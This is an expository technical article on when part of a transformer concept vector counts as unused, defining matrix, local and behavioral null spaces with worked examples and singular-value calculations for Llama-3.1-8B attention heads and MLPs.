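# Reader-relative null spaces in nonlinear transformers: when part of a concept vector counts as unused

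## Concept vectors, the residual stream and what a null space is

A concept vector is a direction in the internal state of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, in the state or to push the model's output toward it. A single component of the network usually responds to only part of a concept vector, and the remainder lies in that component's null space. Whether the remainder is unused depends on what the rest of the network does with the same state.

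### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the network learned for that token. Every layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets all layers exchange information. The vector at each position ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

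Each layer has two steps. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. With h for the vector at one position, the equations in *Selective Steering* (2026) come down to

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h at this and all earlier positions))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where Norm is layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before a component takes it in.

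Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vectors by three matrices. The query and key matrices produce short vectors whose dot products determine how much one position draws on another. The value matrix produces the content to move, and an output matrix turns that content back into a full-length vector, which the head adds to the stream at the receiving position. The MLP multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, without adding anything to the stream.

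A reader is any computation that takes the residual stream as input. One head's key matrix is a reader, and so are all the remaining layers taken together. A reader ignores a vector if adding that vector to the residual stream leaves the reader's output unchanged.

Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, so the state after layer 20 is the state before layer 5 plus everything that layers 5 to 20 added. A vector that layer 5 wrote is still in the sum unless something later cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that they take in a signal and write its negative. Their framework leaves layer normalization aside, and they worked it out on attention-only models with at most two layers, but the additive structure in the two equations above also holds for full-size models.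 *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) notes that a signal from one layer reaches all later layers, and that any of them can read, transform or amplify it.

A vector added to the residual stream therefore has many readers. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that it changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. These readers can respond differently. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that, in three models, freezing all attention scores removed only about 9% of the concept vector's effect, while freezing the attention values removed 64%. Inspecting the attention scores alone would have missed most of what the vector does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports something similar for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, where a vector trained to be added after the attention step raised accuracy as much as one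 added before it.

Some recent models depart from the single stream. The model family in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several parallel streams at each position, and every layer remixes them:

X_next = B X + C F(A X)

Here X holds the streams, A sets how much of each stream the layer F takes in, C sets how much of F's output each stream receives, and B mixes the streams. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams. A typical attention or feed-forward step effectively uses about two of the four, and which two changes with depth. In layers 0 to 21, the first two streams dominate the input at 32 of 44 steps; in layers 22 to 42, the other two dominate at 36 of 42. A stream that one layer uses little can therefore be a main input to another.

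Persistence also varies with depth in this model. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the mixing in layers 0 to 21, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 41%. Switching it off in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by only 1.9%, so in those later layers an addition mostly stays in the stream where it landed. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models. The definition of a null space still applies if we treat the four streams as one long vector and hold the input-dependent mixing weights fixed.

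### How researchers obtain concept vectors

The most widely used recipe, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), is the difference of means. One collects texts that express the concept and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean of h over the positive texts − mean of h over the negative texts

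This takes little data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses only 50 synthetic texts of each kind. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) followed the same pattern on a larger scale in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions.

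A second way to get a concept vector is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes the dot product w·h. Training adjusts the weights w until positive texts tend to score high and negative ones low, and the trained w is the concept vector. Probes are also used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's preferred design is nonlinear, so no single direction captures it, but the paper compares it with linear probes of the form described here.

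Gradient descent can also produce the vector directly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering methods, includes one that adds a trainable vector to the state at each position. This method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the vector, without a classifier, to maximize the probability of responses that express the concept.

Researchers use a concept vector v for detection or steering, however they obtained it. For detection, they take the dot product of v with the state h, and v is called a probe vector. For steering, they replace h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength, and v is called a steering vector. They often use the same vector for both.

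However, probing and steering tend to favor different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The family starts at the difference of means, and toward the other end the formula increasingly discounts directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favored directions nearer to the difference of means than probing did. They calculated all their directions from a formula, so the result may not extend to trained probes. It fits a more general point about detection. A probe is a reader that the researcher attaches from outside, so its success shows that the information is in the stream, but not that any of the network's own readers picks it up. Null spaces address this second question.

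### Null space, reading space and projection

Take a matrix W that multiplies the state. Its null space is the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to any state h changes nothing in the product, since

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such a change harmless to the computation of W. The condition Wv = 0 does not depend on h, so it holds for every input, and it also holds for 100v. Neither property is guaranteed for a reader with nonlinear steps.

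Wv = 0 means that v has a dot product of zero with every row of W. The reading space is the orthogonal complement of the null space, which is the set of vectors at right angles to everything in the null space. It consists of all linear combinations of W's rows. Adding any nonzero vector from the reading space to the input changes W's output.

Every vector splits in exactly one way into a part in each space:

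v = v_read + v_null

Orthogonal projection does the splitting. If the rows of W are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, the projection matrix is

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

and then v_read = Pv and v_null = v − Pv. (If the rows are dependent, the pseudoinverse W⁺ gives the same thing as P = W⁺W.) The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of v, and one can say what share of a vector the matrix ignores.

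That share is large almost by default. A matrix with r independent rows acting on a d-dimensional stream has a null space of d − r dimensions. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the null space of a value matrix with 128 rows has at least 3,968 dimensions, or 97% of the total. A random vector has on average 97% of its squared length in that null space. Finding that most of a concept vector lies in the null space of one head's value matrix therefore provides very little information.

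### An example in three dimensions

Let the stream have three dimensions, let the concept vector be v = (2, 1, 3), and let the reader be the one-row matrix W = [1 0 0], which returns the first coordinate. Here WWᵀ = 1, and P keeps the first coordinate and sets the others to zero. So v_read = (2, 0, 0) and v_null = (0, 1, 3). The squared length of v is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The unused part, v_null, contributes 10 of this, or 71%.

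Now add a second reader, [0 0 1], which returns the third coordinate. It may sit in the same layer or ten layers later.

| Reader | Response to v = (2, 1, 3) | Response to (2, 0, 0) | Response to (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1 0 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| [0 0 1] | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The second reader's response comes entirely from the part that has no effect on the first. Only the direction (0, 1, 0) affects neither reader, and a third reader with nonzero weight on the second coordinate would respond to it.

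Null spaces seldom line up with coordinates so neatly. For the reader [1 1 0], which adds the first two coordinates, the same formula gives v_read = (1.5, 1.5, 0) and v_null = (0.5, −0.5, 3). The ignored part has nonzero entries in both coordinates that the reader uses, but they cancel: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A reader that takes only the first coordinate of v_null returns 0.5, because nothing cancels it. Grant and colleagues make the corresponding point about real weight matrices, that a null-space change is harmless to the matrix product as a whole but not to claims about the individual weight-times-coordinate products inside it.

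### From one matrix to the whole network

Multiplying part of a concept vector by W shows whether W maps that part to zero, but gives no evidence that the rest of the network leaves it unused. The part is unused by the network only if every reader that the state reaches is unaffected by it, including readers in later layers and, through attention, at later token positions. This can happen, but counting matrix rows suggests that it often won't. Thirty-two heads whose value matrices have 128 rows each could together respond to all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream if their rows were independent. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so its input matrix has more than enough rows to respond to every dimension.

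The effect of the mistake depends on what someone does with the ignored part. If a researcher discards (0, 1, 3) as noise and steers with (2, 0, 0), the first reader responds exactly as before, but the second receives 0 instead of 3. If the steering worked through the second reader, it stops working. A researcher who removes part of a vector can check for this by repeating the experiment with the original. Sofroniew and colleagues did so, although they removed a part for a different reason. They projected out the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies, because these disturbed the readings, and reported that their qualitative findings also held with the unprojected vectors.

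Editing along the part of a concept vector that W ignores can still change another reader's output. For example, someone who wants to store information in the stream without disturbing W may choose (0, 1, 3) as a safe direction, but each unit added along it shifts the second reader's output by 3. Tests that measure only W's output won't detect this shift.

The third use is to call two vectors equivalent because they differ only by a null-space part. The vectors (2, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 0) are equivalent for W but not for the pair of readers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this type of claim in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, but their reader is everything from the steered layer to the output scores, which takes the later layers into account. This reader is not a matrix, so their proof replaces it with a linear approximation around a given state.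 Their result about the null space is therefore, strictly speaking, a result about that approximation.

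## Stating the reader, the inputs and the step size

The claim that a nonlinear reader doesn't use part of a concept vector is true or false only once it specifies the reader, the inputs and the step size. If the reader is a matrix, specifying the reader is enough. *SiNGER* (2025), a paper on training small vision models to imitate large ones, notes that the usual matrix method does not directly define a null space for a transformer block, because attention and the activation function make the block nonlinear.

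### The behavioral null space

Grant and colleagues give a definition that works for any function. For a reader ψ and a set of states X, the behavioral null space is

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

The reader, written ψ (psi), is most often everything from some layer to the end of the network, according to Grant and colleagues. X contains the states to which we add the vector v, such as the residual stream before layer 10 at the last token of each of 500 prompts. The length of v matters, so v and 2v are separate candidates, and either may belong to the set without the other. The equality is exact, so v is excluded if adding it changes the output at even one state in X.

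If ψ is a matrix, the definition reduces to the ordinary null space. The definition also covers edits at several token positions. In that case, we concatenate the vectors at all positions into one long state and concatenate the edits in the same way, with zeros at unedited positions.

Adding states to X can only shrink the set. A vector belongs to N(ψ, X ∪ Y) if it passes at every state in X and at every state in Y, so

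N(ψ, X ∪ Y) = N(ψ, X) ∩ N(ψ, Y)

The set of vectors that two readers ψ₁ and ψ₂ both ignore is also the intersection of their separate sets, because we can treat their two outputs as one longer output. This is why (0, 1, 3) was no longer safe in the three-dimensional example once we used the reader [0 0 1] alongside [1 0 0]. For the same reason, a search over a few prompts tends to overstate what a reader ignores, because more prompts can only remove vectors from the set.

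Chaining readers has the opposite effect. If adding v to the input doesn't change the output of ψ, and a later function χ takes in only that output, then χ(ψ(x + v)) = χ(ψ(x)), so adding v doesn't change the output of the chain either. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies this to models that cut an image into square patches and first multiply each patch by a matrix. In one small model, the matrix turns the 3,072 numbers of a patch into 384, which leaves a null space of 2,688 dimensions. Changing a patch within this null space doesn't affect the network's output, because the later layers receive the image only through this matrix.

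This argument doesn't carry over to an attention head in the middle of a transformer, because the residual stream carries v past the head.

### Why the ignored vectors need not form a subspace

The function ReLU(z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the reader

ψ(h) = ReLU(u·h − 1)

where u is a fixed vector, and take a vector v with u·v = 1. The output stays at 0 until u·h exceeds 1.

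At a state with u·h = 0, the output is ReLU(−1) = 0. Adding 0.8v gives ReLU(−0.2), which is still 0, so 0.8v belongs to the behavioral null space for this state. Adding 0.8v again gives ReLU(0.6) = 0.6. The behavioral null space is therefore not closed under addition, so it is not a subspace. At a state with u·h = 1, the output also starts at 0, but adding 0.8v once raises it to 0.8.

| State | Output | After adding 0.8v | After adding 1.6v | Vectors w that the reader ignores at this state |
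|---|---|---|---|---|
| u·h = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | all w with u·w ≤ 1 |
| u·h = 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | all w with u·w ≤ 0 |
| u·h = 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | all w with u·w = 0 |

At the first state, the reader ignores −100v but responds to 1.6v, so testing one sign of v doesn't show how the reader responds to the other. If X contains all three states, only the vectors with u·w = 0 remain. The reader ignores 0.8v at states like the one in the top row, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the direction of v is unused.

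### When X contains every possible state

If X is the whole space, part of the familiar structure returns: the set is closed under addition and negation. Suppose that v and w both belong to N(ψ, X), and take any state x. Since x + v is also in X, we can apply the condition for w at x + v, and then the condition for v at x:

ψ(x + v + w) = ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

So v + w belongs to the set. For negation, apply the condition for v at the state x − v:

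ψ(x − v) = ψ((x − v) + v) = ψ(x)

So −v belongs to it as well. Both steps require the shifted state to be in X. In the ReLU example, X contained only the state h, and h + 0.8v lay outside it.

A subspace must also contain every multiple of its members, and the behavioral null space may not. Let the state be a single number x and let ψ(x) = sin(x). Adding any whole multiple of 2π leaves the sine the same at every x, but adding π, which is half of 2π, turns sin(x) into −sin(x). The behavioral null space is the set {…, −2π, 0, 2π, 4π, …}, which is closed under addition and negation but is not a subspace.

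If a network is built only from matrices, biases and ReLUs, and adding v doesn't change its output at any state, then adding a multiple of v doesn't change it either. Along the line x + tv, the output repeats each time t increases by 1. Its slope changes only finitely many times, so the output is linear in t once t is large enough. A linear function that repeats is constant, and because the output repeats, it has that same constant value along the whole line. This argument doesn't cover transformers, because they also contain softmax and normalization.

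Liu and colleagues define the same set for the nonlinear part of a vision transformer, with X as the whole input space. They prove that, in an attention layer without normalization, some nonzero vector can be added to any state without changing any head's output if the heads' matrices meet three conditions. One condition is that the product of each head's query and key matrices is symmetric. The proof covers only the heads' outputs. For transformers in general, they consider it difficult to find the exact set or even to show that it contains a nonzero vector.

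Most claims about concept vectors also don't need to cover the whole space, which includes states that no text would ever produce. A researcher will usually choose X from states that the model reaches on real inputs, and cannot then use the closure result.

### Three things that share one name

The term "null space" can refer to the null space of a matrix, to a local null space at one state, or to exact invariance over a set of states. The local null space comes from the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the reader's output at a state h. For small t,

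ψ(h + tv) ≈ ψ(h) + tJv

and the local null space consists of all v with Jv = 0. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses the length of Jv as a measure of how far a small step along v moves the output, so that directions in the local null space have length zero.

| | Condition | Depends on the state? | Extends to longer steps? | Subspace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
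| Null space of a matrix | Wv = 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local null space | Jv = 0 at h | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Behavioral null space | ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X | Yes, through X | Not in general | Not in general |

For a nonlinear reader, neither of the last two sets has to contain the other. The ReLU reader has a Jacobian of zero at the state with u·h = 0, so its local null space there is the entire space, yet adding 1.6v changes the output. Conversely, a step of 2π from x = 0 leaves the sine unchanged, but its derivative there is 1, so a small step in the same direction changes it. However, if a reader has a Jacobian J at h, and adding tv to h leaves the output unchanged for every small enough t, then Jv = 0.

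Smooth readers without any threshold have the same problem. For example, ψ(x, y) = x² + y² has output 1 and Jacobian [2 0] at the state (1, 0), so the direction (0, 1) is in the local null space. Adding (0, 0.1) changes the output only to 1.01, but adding (0, 1) changes it to 2, because the states with output 1 form a circle and a straight step leaves it. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through a case of this kind, in which inputs with equal outputs lie on curves. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) describes how to trace such curves for a transformer by following its null directions, which vary from point to point. Steering adds one fixed vector to many different states, and a path traced from one starting point does not show that this is harmless.

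### How much change counts as none

A trained network will seldom return exactly the same output after an edit, so a usable claim that the edit has no effect needs a tolerance. The choice of tolerance matters even for a single matrix. *SiNGER* replaces a feed-forward layer with a matrix by leaving out the activation function and the biases, then looks for the matrix's effective null space, the directions to which it responds weakly. The matrix acts on 1,024 dimensions, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. In one layer, 45 directions have a singular value of at most 0.05, but 251 are left over if one instead keeps the strongest directions until they account for 99.9% of the sum of squared singular values. These counts apply only to the matrix, not to the original layer with its activation function.

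The threshold of 0.05 also makes the step size matter again. It guarantees that the response to v is at most 0.05 times the length of v, so a vector 100 times as long may produce a response 100 times as large.

With a nonlinear reader, one has to decide how to combine the changes at different states. Liu and colleagues require the average change in the output probabilities to stay below a tolerance ε, while Grant and colleagues propose testing the largest change. Suppose v changes the output by 1 on one prompt out of ten and by 0 on the others. The average is 0.1, so v fails at ε = 0.03. Add 90 prompts on which v has no effect, and the average falls to 0.01, so v passes. The set of vectors that pass an average test can therefore grow as one adds inputs, which cannot happen with a test of the largest change. I think anyone who reports an average should also report the largest change.

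Liu and colleagues also checked how far vectors that pass such a test behave like a subspace. They used gradient descent to find 100 vectors that a vision transformer nearly ignores, with ε = 0.033. Shortened copies of these vectors stayed within the tolerance, and so did weighted averages of pairs. These properties held only within a certain range of coefficients, so they don't show that the model would ignore an arbitrarily long step. Shuffling the entries of a learned vector, which changes its direction but not its length, made the model's predictions much worse, so direction mattered as well as length.

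Language models show a similar dependence on step size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the state at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, but larger ones had a clear effect. In Gemma-2-9B, a 30-degree rotation toward a poverty direction, which moves the state by about half its length, made the model continue a neutral prompt with a story about a man too poor to buy food. A test with much smaller steps could have made the same direction look unused.

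The experiment also shows why a tolerance needs an output measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions but abandoned it. When they measured the output by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Some directions never reached the common threshold, and others crossed it after a tiny turn. It is still unclear why the models resist small changes. The researchers suspect a form of error correction but allow that the models may simply have learned to be robust.

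The effect of a short step also depends on the starting state. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes can affect it greatly.

### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A reader's output often depends on more than the state that someone edits. If the edit is at the last token, for example, the later layers also draw on the vectors at all earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues include this by giving ψ a second input, the context. Let C be the set of all contexts of interest and C₁ a smaller set within it. They define the dormant behavioral changes as

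V(ψ, X, C₁, C) = N(ψ, X, C₁) \ N(ψ, X, C)

The backslash means "without", so these are the vectors that have no effect in any context in C₁ but have an effect in some other context in C. Widening the contexts from C₁ to C removes exactly these vectors from the behavioral null space.

Adding one term to the ReLU reader shows this. Let ψ(h, c) = ReLU(u·h + c − 1), where c is a number that attention brings in from earlier tokens, and start again from u·h = 0. With c = 0, adding 0.8v changes nothing. With c = 0.5, the output is 0 before the edit and ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 after it. If every test prompt has c = 0, testing will not reveal the effect. Grant and colleagues construct a small ReLU circuit in which an edit flips the prediction only in one range of contexts. They note that no one can check every possible context, and recommend testing edits for sensitivity to context.

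A dormant direction is one that a reader would respond to but along which the model's natural states do not vary. The term describes how those states are distributed, whereas "dormant behavioral change" describes an edit whose effect depends on the context.

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) draws a related distinction for causal effects in general. Its example is inserting "Answer in a politically neutral tone" into a prompt, which matters if the earlier text was about politics and otherwise does little or nothing. The paper calls an effect dormant if an intervention alone does not change the probability of an event, but does in combination with some other intervention. Because this definition compares overall probabilities, opposite effects can cancel. A vector that raises the probability of a refusal by 0.1 on half of the prompts and lowers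 it by 0.1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. A claim that the vector is unused should therefore rest on the size of the change on each input, not the net change.

### Vectors that layers read but the output does not show

When ψ is all the remaining layers together, v can belong to the behavioral null space even though individual layers respond to it. For example, a state (x, y) might pass through two layers. Layer 1 adds the second coordinate to the first, which gives (x + y, y). Layer 2 subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which restores (x, y). The output is the first coordinate, x, so changing y does not affect it.

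Suppose we add (0, 1) to the state (3, 0). After layer 1, the first coordinate is 4 instead of 3. After layer 2, it is 3 with or without the edit, so the output is the same. Both layers read the added vector, and their responses cancel. Without layer 2, the edit would shift the output by 1.

This can also happen without cancellation. A layer may pass on a changed value that stays below a later layer's threshold, as in the first row of the ReLU table. The output measure can also hide a response. If one records only which next token is most likely, that token's probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the record. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that moving from one prompt's state to another's typically crosses a single boundary between stable regions, even though hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switch sign along the way.

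Grant and colleagues judge whether an edit is harmful relative to the claim it supports. An edit in the behavioral null space of all the remaining layers is harmless to a claim about their joint output, but it can undermine a claim about what one of them computes. They also describe a dimension that affects the output only through its sign. Changing its value from 2 to 0.5 does not harm the claim that the network uses this dimension to decide between two answers, but it would matter to a claim about an intermediate layer that responds to the exact value. They conclude that no single list of harmless edits can hold for every claim.

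### A template for the claim

A claim that someone can test has this form:

> Adding s·v to the residual stream before layer [number], at [token positions], for every s in [range], changes [output measure] of [reader] by at most [tolerance] on [every input, or the average input] in [set of inputs].

The table shows it filled in for an invented case, where v is the part of a sentiment vector that the value matrix of one head in layer 12 maps to zero.

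| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The component or range of layers, and where its output is taken | Layer 12 to the final next-token probabilities |
| Positions | Every token position that receives the vector | The last token only |
| Inputs | The set that the claim covers, including the context before the edited token | 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens |
| Step size | A range with both signs, relative to the length of the state | Up to 20% of the state's length, along v and −v |
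| Output measure | The quantity to compare with and without the edit | KL divergence between the two next-token distributions |
| Tolerance | The largest permitted change, and whether it applies to each input or to the average | 0.01 on every passage |

The step size has to be a range because a vector can leave a reader's output unchanged at one length and change it at another, shorter or longer. The positions matter because two edits that have no effect separately may have one together, as 0.8v did when we added it twice.

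In the invented case, the claim would be false if even one of the 1,000 Wikipedia passages had a divergence of 0.02. The same divergence on computer code would not make it false, because the claim covers only those passages. A response in layer 15 that later layers cancel would not make it false either, because the reader in the claim is the whole range of layers. Claiming that layer 15 ignores the vector would require naming layer 15 as the reader and measuring its output.

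## Computing what one attention head or one layer ignores

The easiest readers to examine are the matrices through which a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, because the calculation needs only the weights. The numbers below are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of its 32 layers has 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and an MLP with 14,336 neurons. Each head has 128 dimensions, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face.

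### The calculation for one matrix

Before a matrix W takes in the state h, Llama's normalization divides h by its root mean square, rms(h), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the result is

W G h / rms(h)

so the matrix that acts on the residual stream is WG, not W. Suppose that the reader [1 1 0] from the three-dimensional example has gains of 1, 2 and 1. It then acts as [1 2 0]. The vector (0.5, −0.5, 3), which [1 1 0] ignores, now gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 before the division, and the share of (2, 1, 3) in the reading space falls from 32% to 23%. Adding a vector also changes rms(h). The calculation holds rms(h) fixed, so it covers only the direct effect, and the change of scale needs its own check.

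The next step is the singular value decomposition of WG. It finds perpendicular directions a₁, a₂, … of length 1 in the residual stream, with a singular value σ₁, σ₂, … for each, in descending order. The matrix stretches aᵢ by the factor σᵢ, and its responses to different aᵢ are at right angles to each other. For any vector v, therefore,

‖WGv‖² = σ₁²(a₁·v)² + σ₂²(a₂·v)² + …

The null space consists of all vectors that are perpendicular to every aᵢ with a nonzero singular value.

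We then choose a threshold τ, count the directions with σᵢ > τ as read, and project v onto them:

v_read = sum of (aᵢ·v)aᵢ over all i with σᵢ > τ

share read = ‖v_read‖² / ‖v‖²

With τ = 0, this gives the same v_read as the projection formula P = W⁺W with WG in place of W. On a computer, τ must be slightly above zero because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) avoids counting nonzero singular values for this reason.

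The share needs a baseline. A random vector has on average 3.1% of its squared length in a reading space of 128 out of 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A head that reads 5% of a concept vector therefore reads far more than chance would give, even though it ignores the other 95%.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular directions of weight matrices with the directions along which a model's states vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets overlapped clearly at the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. A concept vector computed from differences between states probably leans toward these directions whatever concept it represents, so vectors for unrelated concepts at the same layer make a better baseline than random vectors.

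### Applying it to each reader

Queries, keys and values need separate calculations because they have different roles. A vector in a head's query reading space can change where the edited token attends. A vector in the key reading space can change how much attention that token receives, and a vector in the value reading space can change what the head copies from it to other tokens. All three calculations use the gain of the normalization before attention. The MLP and the unembedding each use the gain of their own normalization.

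Llama rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position before taking their dot product. A rotation never turns a nonzero vector into zero, so it doesn't affect what the query and key matrices ignore. Bias terms don't affect this either, since they are the same before and after the edit.

Llama's MLP has two input matrices, gate and up. It applies an activation function to the output of one and multiplies the result by the output of the other. To find vectors that both matrices ignore, we stack the matrices into one with 28,672 rows. The unembedding has one row per vocabulary token, or 128,256 rows according to *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).

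A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows, which gives a lower limit for each null space:

| Reader in Llama-3.1-8B | Rows | Dimensions ignored, at least | Average share of a random vector read, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys or values of one head | 128 | 3,968 | 3.1% |
| All keys of a layer | 1,024 | 3,072 | 25% |
| All values of a layer | 1,024 | 3,072 | 25% |
| All keys and values of a layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 50% |
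| All queries of a layer | 4,096 | 0 | 100% |
| MLP gate and up matrices | 28,672 | 0 | 100% |
| Unembedding | 128,256 | 0 | 100% |

In this model, a layer's value matrices can't read the whole residual stream, because there are only eight of them, each shared by four query heads. Even together, the layer's keys and values ignore at least half of the stream's dimensions. But its queries alone can read the whole stream, and so can its MLP, so there may be no direction that the layer as a whole ignores exactly.

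### Why large null spaces have a small intersection

Three planes through the origin in three-dimensional space usually share only the origin, even though each plane is two-dimensional. Two different planes meet in a line, and the third usually crosses that line at a single point.

The query heads in a Llama layer work the same way. If all their rows are independent, one head leaves 3,968 dimensions unread, two heads leave 3,840, and all 32 leave none. A layer can therefore read all of a concept vector even if each head ignores 97% of it. If the 32 reading spaces are at right angles to each other, the 32 shares of about 3% add up to 100%.

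To find what a group of heads ignores, we have to stack their matrices and decompose the stacked matrix, because adding up the share of a vector that each head reads doesn't work in general. For example, on a two-dimensional stream, the reader [1 0] reads none of the vector (0, 1), and the reader [1 0.1] has about 1% of the vector's squared length in its reading space. Together they read 100% of it, because the two rows are independent and so span the plane.

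Its singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07, so its exact rank is 2. Only one singular value exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so with that threshold (0, 1) counts as almost entirely ignored. Both answers are valid because the pair responds to (0, 1), but about 14 times more weakly than to (1, 0).

One can measure from the weights how much the reading spaces of real heads overlap. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use the sum of squared cosines of the angles between two reading spaces, which equals the number of shared dimensions when the angles are all 0 or 90 degrees. This sum averages m²/d for two random spaces of dimension m in a stream of dimension d. That is about 5 out of 64 dimensions for heads in GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional stream, and would be 4 out of 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.

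In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between query matrices differed more from the random baseline than those of any other pairing. Heads with the same known function tended to share more of their reading spaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined the head in one model that attends most strongly to the previous token. Two other heads in its layer read from spaces about as similar to its own as random spaces would be, and others read from spaces much less similar than that. Overlap therefore varies too much between heads for a row count to determine what they jointly ignore.

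### Where exact rank and effective rank part

Researchers usually report singular values for products of two matrices. The attention score between a query at position i and a key at position j depends on the states through x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j, where x is the normalized state. *SVD-Attention* (2026) decomposes W_QᵀW_K, which yields one set of directions for queries and another for keys. For values, the product is W_O W_V, where W_O is the head's output matrix. Neither product can have more nonzero singular values than the head has dimensions.

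It is better to set thresholds on these products than on W_V alone, because a threshold on W_V depends partly on an arbitrary division of scale between W_V and W_O. Doubling W_V and halving W_O changes neither what the head does nor the exact null space, but it doubles every singular value of W_V, so more directions would pass a fixed threshold. The product of the two matrices stays the same. Where four heads share a value matrix, one can stack their four products.

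Several measures are called effective rank or something similar, and they can give very different numbers. The table compares them on an invented matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. "Energy" is the sum of the squared singular values.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of nonzero singular values | 100 |
| 99%-energy rank | Fewest singular values that make up 99% of the energy | 99 |
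| Pseudo-rank | Fewest singular values that make up 95% of their plain sum | 95 |
| Entropy-based rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all σ | 88 |
| Stable rank | Energy divided by σ₁² | 2 |

The stable rank is low because one large singular value accounts for most of the energy, although the matrix also responds to 99 other directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), a paper on compressing models, prefers the entropy-based measure for this reason. The stable rank would be especially misleading as evidence for what a matrix ignores.

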